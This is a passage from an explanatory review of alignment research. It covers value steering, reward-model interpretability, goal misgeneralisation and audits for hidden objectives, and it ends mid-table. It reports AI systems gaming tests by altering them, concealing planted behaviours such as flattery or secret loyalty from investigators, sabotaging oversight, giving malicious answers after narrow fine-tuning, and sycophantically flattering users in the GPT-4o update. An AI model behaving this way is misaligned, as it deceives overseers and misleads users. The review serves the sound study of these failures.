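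Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards a value made a model more likely to call a story relevant to that value and, when the story ended in a decision, more likely to choose the option that fitted the value. Steering away had the opposite effect. The directions can therefore influence decisions, but this doesn't establish how much the models rely on them without steering.

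Steering had no clear effect on the models' judgments of the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation may be that steering rarely changes an answer a model is certain about, and the models were already nearly certain whether each description was relevant. The researchers had removed stories the models were nearly certain about from the other two tests.

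Some of the steered answers suggest that the directions track a topic more than a value. One story describes a scientist who keeps working on an unpopular theory out of ego, and it explicitly rules out courage as the motive. Qwen3-8B normally classified the story as unrelated to courage. After steering, it classified the story as related and gave the contrast between ego and courage as the reason. That answer is defensible, since a story can be about courage by describing its absence. But a direction for the topic of harm would be active for both a threat and a safety warning, which a designer would need to tell apart.

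As an outside check on the probes, the researchers had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the stories. The ratings largely matched the probes' scores, which makes it less likely that the probes only reflect quirks of GPT-4o. But all of these models learned from similar text, so the match is only indirect evidence that the probes' scores fit people's judgments.

### Trained-in values and prompted values

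Researchers can find a value direction by telling a model to hold the value and recording how its activity changes. Han, Lim and colleagues tested whether this direction matches the one found when a model expresses the value without instructions, in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026). They used ten values from Schwartz's theory, which is also the basis of the questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues gave to language models.

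The researchers collected 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations. Models answered them both without special instructions and with a prompt describing a value, such as a love of excitement and novelty. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers checked the results against human judgments. They then used a difference of means to compute one direction for the trained-in value and another for the prompted value.

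The two directions partly overlapped at every layer. To isolate what was unique to each, Han and colleagues removed the part that lay along the other, using the same subtraction as in ablation. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with each version and measured how much more strongly it expressed the values. The table gives averages over the ten values and five languages:

| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
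|---|---|---|
| Trained-in | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unique to trained-in | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Unique to prompted | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The directions came from English answers but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they weren't specific to English words. Steering moved the questionnaire answers more than the free-form answers, even though the free-form scale was longer. A large effect on a questionnaire may therefore exaggerate how much steering changes what a model writes.

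The part unique to prompting had a surprisingly large effect on the questionnaire. Han and colleagues found that the difference between the prompted and trained-in directions was similar for all ten values. Steering along this difference made models follow instructions more closely on tasks unrelated to values, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender. It also made them more likely to obey harmful instructions. A direction found by prompting can therefore combine a value with a general tendency to follow instructions, much as the direction for "works" in the coding example was mostly a direction for polish.

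The shared part looked more like a value concept. When the researchers reduced the ten shared directions to two dimensions, related values fell near each other in a rough version of Schwartz's circle. Those two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation. The unique parts didn't form a circle like this. The shared directions' arrangement suggests that the model relates values to one another roughly as people do, but the analysis doesn't test whether the model and a person would call the same answer benevolent.

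Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. To limit this, Han and colleagues used the strongest push that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than five points. That rules out the explanation that steering made the model incoherent. But a knowledge test would probably not detect an increase in obedience, which the researchers found only because they looked for it.

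### When moral goodness affects grammar

A good deed and a good sentence are good in different ways. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart as people do. In 2023, Leshinskaya and Aleksandr Chakroff studied moral and hedonic value (roughly, how pleasant something is) in language models.

The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very bad to very good, then made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. For example, one version of a sentence about donating a kidney began "I donating my kidney". One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another for grammar, with an average of 41 ratings per sentence on each scale. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05.

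The models' grammar ratings correlated with morality at 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. Grammatical errors hardly affected the two models' moral ratings, which agreed closely with people's, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98. Large closed models mostly kept morality and grammar separate.

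Morality also affected ratings of economic value. In a second set of sentences, each action took place near an unrelated object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the price. This result is harder to interpret because the models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and saving a life might reasonably count for more than a watch. The researchers compared the ratings with shop prices rather than with people's answers to the same question.

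Cho and colleagues calculated a morality direction inside the models from 48 good actions and 48 bad ones. To address the common objection that a probe finds whatever researchers train it to find, they tested the direction on 464 other moral scenarios from earlier research, where its projections followed people's ratings. They also tested it on features unrelated to value, such as the sizes of animals and the temperatures of US states, and found no significant correlation, so the direction doesn't respond to just anything that people can rate from low to high.

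Next, they altered the morality direction while the models rated grammar and prices. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results, so they subtracted twice as much, which reverses the information instead of removing it. In the coding example, ordinary ablation changes a polish of 4 to 0, while this double ablation changes it to −4.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, double ablation reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, but improved its grammar ratings. The correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated features, such as animal size, did not change consistently. This is strong evidence that the morality direction was influencing judgments of grammar and price.

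Cho and colleagues' description of the confusion as repaired seems too strong if it means the model was ready to use. The improvement varied between layers, with a best result of 0.55, and the same change made the model worse at judging morality. A developer would have to apply the change only when morality was irrelevant.

The researchers also considered whether moral and grammar ratings are correlated only because bad deeds and bad grammar are both unusual in text. They selected sentences that were about equally predictable to Qwen2.5-7B at each level of grammar, and the correlation between the model's two ratings was still 0.40.

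Base models had the same overlap in their activity, so preference training wasn't needed to create it. Cho and colleagues suspect the overlap comes from the many uses of words like "good", and suggest it could help explain why training a model on one kind of harmful behaviour sometimes produces others. A reward model with this overlap might give a correct bug fix a lower score because the program belonged to an aggressive debt collector.

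### What a reward model contains and what its score uses

Reward models are easier to study in one respect, because everything they compute ends in a single number. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that tests the activity just before this final step. For each model, they trained probes to classify answers by harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels came from two existing datasets, and each probe had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples.

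One of the best reward models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6% when the probes had two labels, such as harmful and harmless. A baseline version of the same Llama model averaged 75.2%. The largest difference was in harmlessness, at 90.9% compared with 80.4%. With three labels, the reward model's average fell to 67.0%. Huo and colleagues say their baselines were also trained on preference data, so the comparison can't show how much of the information came from preference training.

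Some of the scores may be weak evidence of what the models represent. Five reward models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. This could happen if their probes had learned to always give the most common label. The researchers merged some labels to make the classes more even, but the main table doesn't include the score such a probe would get.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. A reward model calculates its score from its final activity:

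score = w · activity + b

The list of numbers w is called the reward head, and b is a constant. Only the part of the activity that lies along w can affect the score. If w is (0, 1) in the coding example, the score depends entirely on polish, although a probe could still use the first number to detect whether the code worked. Huo and colleagues' results are compatible with a reward model that has information about correctness but gives it no weight.

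Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to train an assistant. For every dimension, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the assistant's win rate against the untrained version was above 0.8. But some reward models were trained on more data than others, which could have improved both the probe's accuracy and the win rate.

They also measured how close the reward model's activity on each answer was to its typical activity for each of the six dimensions. They took closeness as a sign that the model relied on that dimension, though it shows only resemblance. The measure was still useful in training. When they skipped answers that weren't close to any dimension, the assistant won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training and 54.3% after skipping the same number of answers at random. The random comparison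 makes it unlikely that the gain came just from training on fewer answers.

Because the reward head is a single direction, researchers can also calculate how much each part of the network adds to the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these calculations with interventions in two reward models, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each intervention, he replaced one component's activity for one answer with its activity for the other and measured the change in score.

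The average rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings would have agreed if the calculations had identified the components that matter. They may differ because a component can add little to the score directly but strongly affect later components, or because other components compensate when researchers change it. The preprint has a single author and tests only two models, but if Nadaf is right, the components that contribute most to a score are not necessarily the ones that cause it.

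### Features with names

Sparse autoencoders can describe what a score depends on. If a feature has a strength of 3 for an answer and its direction has a projection of 0.5 onto the reward head, it adds 1.5 points to the score. Adding up the contributions of all the active features gives only an approximate score, because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the model's activity perfectly.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so researchers can trace each score to a few features. This design leaves less doubt that the features affect the score, but someone still has to decide what each feature means. Researchers often ask a language model to describe some of the texts that activate a feature, and a description such as "correct statements" may fit those texts but not others that activate it.

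*SparseRM* (2025) uses features from the language model Gemma 2 9B to predict preferences. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, four of the ten most important features concerned whether a statement was correct. Others responded to jokes and pranks, or to concluding statements. A feature for jokes might reasonably help identify false statements, but one for conclusions may be a shortcut that helps only because of how people wrote the answers in that dataset.

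*SAFER* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a reward model, keeps the features rated most relevant to safety, and uses them to decide how to corrupt or clean the preference data. This tests the features more strictly than reading their descriptions does, because a feature with a convincing name but no connection to safety should help little with either task.

Concept-bottleneck reward models start from the names. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, trained a model to give each answer ten separate scores, for concepts such as correctness, honesty, safety and readability. The final reward is a weighted sum:

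reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Each c is an answer's score for one concept, and the weights depend on the prompt. Suppose the page of explanation scores 0 for correctness and 2 for readability, while the two-line fix scores 2 and 1. With weights of 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for readability, the page wins by 1.4 to 1.3. A designer who sees these weights can swap them, and the fix then wins by 1.7 to 0.6. An ordinary reward model has no such setting for the designer to change.

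Each score has to measure the concept it is named after. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by choosing which of two answers was better on each concept. If it mistakes confident writing for correctness, the correctness score will contain the same error. Laguna and colleagues also found that collecting the most informative labels, rather than random ones, improved the concept scores faster but made little difference to how well the model predicted preferences. The model could evidently predict preferences about equally well with less accurate concept scores, so accurate predictions did not guarantee that the concepts were right.

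Features that a model learns without concept labels don't come with names. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) studies the preferences of language models that judge answers. One of its baselines reduces each answer to 32 numbers before scoring it. Training adjusts those numbers only to predict which answer the judge preferred, so nothing in the training makes any of them correspond to a concept people would recognise.

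### Who supplies the examples

Calculating a direction for helpfulness requires deciding which examples are helpful, and in much of this research a language model made that decision. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model's direction with directions for eleven named concepts, using 10,000 random directions to show how much overlap to expect by chance. When a different language model wrote the contrasting texts used to calculate the concept directions, those directions changed by more than the overlaps being measured.

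Comparing with random directions can't detect this problem, because each set of texts may give a direction that overlaps with the reward more than chance would predict. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement with texts from several models, or from people, and report only the results that stay the same. Cho and colleagues' check against ratings from earlier research is also useful, because those ratings didn't depend on the sentences that defined the direction.

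The same question about whose judgments count applies to the preference data. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one reward direction shared by all raters and a personal adjustment for each. One of their datasets included 200 people, half of whom had made at least 225 comparisons. The shared direction predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Adding the personal adjustments made no measurable difference.

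The method might have missed real differences between people, so the researchers tested it on data with known preferences. They invented 60 users with different preferences, and each user's own direction predicted that user's choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's direction did. They also added an artificial preference to data from real people, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can evidently find strong personal preferences that the reward model's activity represents as directions, but it could still miss weaker preferences or ones represented differently.

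The researchers could recover a direction for the raters as a group from this reward model's activity, but they couldn't recover the differences between individual raters. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't mean that the raters wanted the same things.

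## Training experiments that separate the intended concept from a substitute

Measurements inside a trained network often can't separate two concepts that always occurred together during training. Researchers can instead train a system on cases where the intended concept and a substitute agree, then test it on cases where they disagree. Its behaviour in the test shows which one it was following.

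### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is a simple video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to cross its levels from left to right while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

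The agents could still jump and dodge as well as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a system in a new situation remains capable but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They think it could be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable system can do more harm pursuing the wrong goal.

Training depends only on the rewards the agent earns, so it couldn't penalise the substitute. In every training level, running to the end earned the same 10 points as fetching the coin. Training also couldn't penalise the substitute reporter in the SmartVault, since both reporters answered every training question correctly.

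Suppose the developers now place the coin at random in 2% of levels, and an agent that always runs right hits half of those coins by accident. If it finishes every other level, it averages 9.9 points, compared with 10 for an agent that heads for the coin. Over enough levels, even this small difference can affect what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

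This remedy works because the game awards points for the coin wherever it is. If raters never run the code, training on more of their comparisons would only reward the substitute again.

When two goals fit the training equally well, which one a system learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect substitutes to have an advantage when they rely on simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training did not distinguish between colour and shape as the goal, so going to the gem was a mistake only if the designers had intended the agents to seek the line.

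Behaviour doesn't always identify the substitute exactly. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, so the researchers needed further tests to confirm that "move right" was the better description. The network output that chose actions had learned to favour a direction, while the output that predicted future reward had learned to associate reward with a location. A single network can evidently learn one substitute for choosing actions and another for predicting reward.

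A low score after the change could also mean that the agent no longer acts competently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the substitute goal. Its agents did well on levels where the two goals agreed. On levels where the goals disagreed, the agents' substitute score rose as their true score fell, which is good evidence that they were competently pursuing the substitute.

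### Asking which concept was meant

A system that notices the ambiguity could ask about it. Stuart Armstrong calls one such approach concept extrapolation, which aims to extend a concept safely to situations that the training data didn't cover. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this approach on the same game.

Their agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the end. It then explored 50 levels with coins in random places, without receiving any reward there. By comparing the new images with the ones that had earned a reward, the algorithm produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. It could then either pursue the average of the two or show a person a typical image for each and ask which was right. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

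| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did barely better than random rightward moves, probably because it avoided monsters better. One answer from a person raised the result by about 6 percentage points over pursuing the average of both hypotheses, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds its hypotheses. Armstrong and one of his co-authors also worked for a company, Aligned AI. The claim that goal generalisation is solvable rests on a single game.

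*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the variation across a person's demonstrations to identify which features the demonstrations leave unclear. For example, someone who wants to keep a cup away from a laptop will tend to keep it away every time, while a distance they don't care about will vary more. The robot compares the variation in each feature with the variation it would expect if the person cared about that feature and if they didn't. When the evidence is weak, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

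Both methods work only if the candidates include the right alternative. A robot whose list of features doesn't include noise can't ask whether noise matters. Language models can consider a much wider range of candidates, and *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) found that they can often resolve an ambiguous task by asking the user informative questions. A developer could ask the coding assistant's raters whether "helpful" means that an answer reads well or that the code runs. Most would probably say that the code runs, even if they had tended to choose answers that read well.

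### Searching for a hidden objective

Asking works only if someone suspects an ambiguity. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue whatever it believed reward models favour, then tested whether teams of researchers who did not know this objective could find it. One technique they introduced was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, because a model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

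*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour.

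The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a third model write many different openings, which the model being questioned continued as plain text, outside the format of a conversation.

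Tools that examine the target's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which had looked promising for explaining reward scores, gave little benefit on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence that the investigator didn't use well.

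With the best tool, the investigator identified more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, but did much worse on those learned from conversations. The weaker result is a serious concern because assistants learn a great deal from example conversations. The test was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because every model had exactly one planted behaviour, while a developer examining a new assistant doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

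### Bad code and malicious answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for dictators and suggestions to commit crimes. Researchers call this unplanned change in the model's values emergent misalignment.

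*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and found that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the model's behaviour seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer's intentions.

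Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so they suggested that the training drew on a concept the model already had.

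To look for this concept, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the model with each one. The most effective feature, which they named "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

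Their explanation is that the base model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. A model imitating a bad character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens its tendency to imitate that character, including the character's views on crime and dictators. Wentworth hoped that preference training would lead a network to use the concept of human values it already had. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice led the model to use its existing concept of a bad character in the same way.

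### Why the bad conduct spreads

Other evidence supports part of this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with individual features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought fine-tuned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

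Nadaf tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model already had the concept before fine-tuning. He had the model process the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one, and recorded how its activity differed. The differences from four unrelated topics overlapped far more than expected by chance. When he removed this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

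The result from adding the pattern is more convincing than the result from removing it, because removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which left nothing to spread. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce the most revealing part of the original experiment. Its answers were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

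A different explanation is that fine-tuning damages what kept the model safe. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour on many subjects depends on a few shared directions, which training on insecure code suppresses or reverses. Vetter and colleagues did find that fine-tuning strengthened the bad features and also suppressed safety-related ones. But Wang and colleagues saw the same broad effect after fine-tuning models that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't be the whole explanation.

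Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the effect involves a general persona. They used the original model's activity to measure how close 822 test questions were to the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to act as an evil character didn't produce this pattern.

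They also found that the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5% when they changed the format, rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned on different datasets developed very similar misalignment directions. Li and colleagues found the same for medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

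The correlation with distance is partly a product of the method, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer. In three of the four datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a malicious answer. But the correlation appeared across many layers, and open-endedness can't explain it for insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's activity before fine-tuning can predict how well it behaves on particular questions afterwards.

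Distance helps explain where the bad conduct appears, but not why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes malicious rather than just ignorant. The persona explanation accounts for the malice, although it needs to allow for more than one kind of bad character. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Similar directions can come from different parts of a network, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sets out tests for whether they share the same parts. The evidence best supports the view that models have several overlapping concepts of bad conduct, which different training data strengthen to different degrees.

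### Learning to cheat

Developers are unlikely to train an assistant on insecure code deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. For example, a coding assistant might earn its reward by altering the tests instead of fixing the program. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on a model that learned to cheat in a production setting, meaning the kind of training that developers use for their own products. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, writing that the cheating generalised broadly to misaligned behaviour.

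Wang and colleagues got a more limited result. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks gave no malicious answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active. A developer who tested only for malice would have missed these changes and could have concluded that the cheating was confined to code.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) introduces a task that records both whether an answer passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct, so cheating can be measured directly. Models learned to cheat when just 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other tasks.

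One possible remedy resembles the security-course version of the insecure-code experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) cites research in which an "inoculation-style" intervention reduced the misalignment caused by training on cheating. The training instructions request or permit the unwanted behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn to associate it with bad intentions. The model may still cheat, but the cheating is weaker evidence about its character.

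### Training on good conduct

Good examples may be able to weaken a general concept of bad conduct that a few thousand bad examples have strengthened. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code. Fewer than 200 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced them to 0.5%. This suggests that the model still had its concept of good conduct and that fine-tuning had changed whether the concept guided its answers. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

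*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports that rewarding beneficial traits also improves behaviour on other subjects and under hostile prompts. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples that fitted a written constitution. The model became safer even in categories of harm left out of those examples. The paper also compared constitutions based on different ethical perspectives and found that their ranking could change as the tests moved further from the training data. A developer who chose the best constitution on familiar questions could therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar ones.

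The hopeful reading of these results is that models have a fairly general concept of good and bad conduct, so developers don't need to teach good behaviour one case at a time. The worrying reading is that this same generality allows a small amount of bad training to make a model behave badly on many subjects at once. Both can be true, because a model can have a concept of good conduct without being guided by it.

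But "good conduct" may be too simple a description of what spreads. Liu and colleagues trained models on 49 individual values from Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect on 66. Let a be how often the original model sided with a value when it conflicted with another, and a′ how often the trained model did. Their measure of the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rate rises

(a′ − a) / a if it falls

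If training on honesty raises a model's rate for considerateness from 60% to 80%, the effect is 0.5. If the rate instead falls to 30%, the effect is −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effects, while similarity between the model's activity when it acted on each value had a correlation of 0.45. No such measure could exceed about 0.89, because training on one value can affect another more than the reverse. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore have quite different effects, and even the better measure leaves most of the variation unexplained.

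Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. This would be surprising if models represented all good values along one direction, but less so if they associate warmth with agreeing with people.

The combination of values a model is trained on matters too. Liu and colleagues trained models on 64 sets of six values and tested how well each model kept to its values after they had written a contrary answer for it. Models did better when the six values had more similar activity, with a correlation of 0.43.

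### Whether human-like representations help

A system may learn the intended values more easily if it already sorts actions much as people do. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, starts with a mathematical argument. Suppose that a system knows the values y₁ and y₂ of two actions and has to predict the value of a third. In a simple case of their model, the prediction is

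c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

where c is the similarity between the new action and each known one, and p is the similarity between the known ones. Suppose a person rates two thefts at −4 and −8, with p at 0.5. If c is 0.75, the system predicts −6 for a third theft. If the system sees less resemblance and c is only 0.25, it predicts −2, and is more likely to try the theft to find out. Wynn and colleagues show that errors about how new actions resemble known ones do more damage than errors about how the known ones resemble each other.

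One experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, which people had rated for morality and for similarity to one another. Simple learning algorithms, using similarity judgments from various language models, learned from feedback on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25. When the similarity judgments were closer to people's, the algorithms chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and afterwards. In simulations, the algorithms did worse with badly distorted similarities than with none.

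The same approach worked for most of the ten values they studied. The exception was an action's difficulty, where human-like similarity made no significant difference on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. As a control, the researchers rewarded algorithms for choosing longer descriptions, and human-like similarity no longer worked best. The benefit therefore seems specific to learning what people care about. But all 50 actions concerned justice, the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the algorithms could not change their representations as they learned.

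Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make the stronger claim that a system has to match a person's concepts before it can match their values. For example, if a programmer doesn't use a debugger because she has never heard of one, a system that assumes she knows about debuggers may conclude that she dislikes them. Rane and colleagues prove that ignoring a person's concepts in this way can cause systematic errors in inverse reinforcement learning, and propose inferring concepts and values together. *Concept Alignment* (2024) extends the argument to AI systems in general and suggests using methods from cognitive science to compare concepts.

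More capable models may not automatically have human-like concepts. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared language models with people's judgments of meaning. Models that scored higher on standard tests generally matched people better, but several open models with much lower scores matched people better than GPT-5.4. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that larger models gave more human-like answers about which words are similar, but their internal representations were not more human-like. Small models may therefore contain human-like concepts that they can't use in their answers. Like the tests of the Platonic representation hypothesis, neither result concerns values directly.

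### From small experiments to frontier systems

The CoinRun agents were small networks that started with no knowledge of coins. Frontier systems, the most capable models available, start from base models that already contain concepts of coins, bugs and helpfulness, so they are less likely to lack the intended concept altogether. But whatever a system's size, training can't penalise a substitute goal if it rewards that goal and the intended one equally. This happens, for example, when raters can't tell a working fix from one that only looks convincing.

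Emergent misalignment occurs in large models as well as small ones. Wang and colleagues cite experiments with models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and they produced it in GPT-4o and o3-mini, which OpenAI was offering commercially at the time. The training data were less realistic. Broad misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. When the models were trained on ordinary text written by people, misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

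A developer would probably notice if three-quarters of the code in a dataset was insecure. Wang and colleagues worry more about future tasks that are too hard for people to check, where training could reward many wrong answers without anyone noticing. It is unclear whether later training would remove the damage. A small amount of good data removed it in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but reinforcement learning made the cheating worse in those of Khalifa and Khan, possibly because the good data contradicted the bad behaviour while the reinforcement learning continued to reward it.

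Success in finding planted or known problems carries over less well to the full training of a frontier system. Wang and colleagues already knew what behaviour to look for, could produce it easily, and compared models from just before and after a short fine-tuning run. Frontier training is much longer and changes many things at once, so a harmful change may not stand out among the others.

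## What deployed systems show

Released systems are harder to study than systems in an experiment because outsiders usually see only their behavior. But released systems receive requests that nobody thought to include in an experiment, and their failures show which mistakes the developers' tests missed.

### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained in more detail what had changed.

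OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, which measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

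Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on the weights:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
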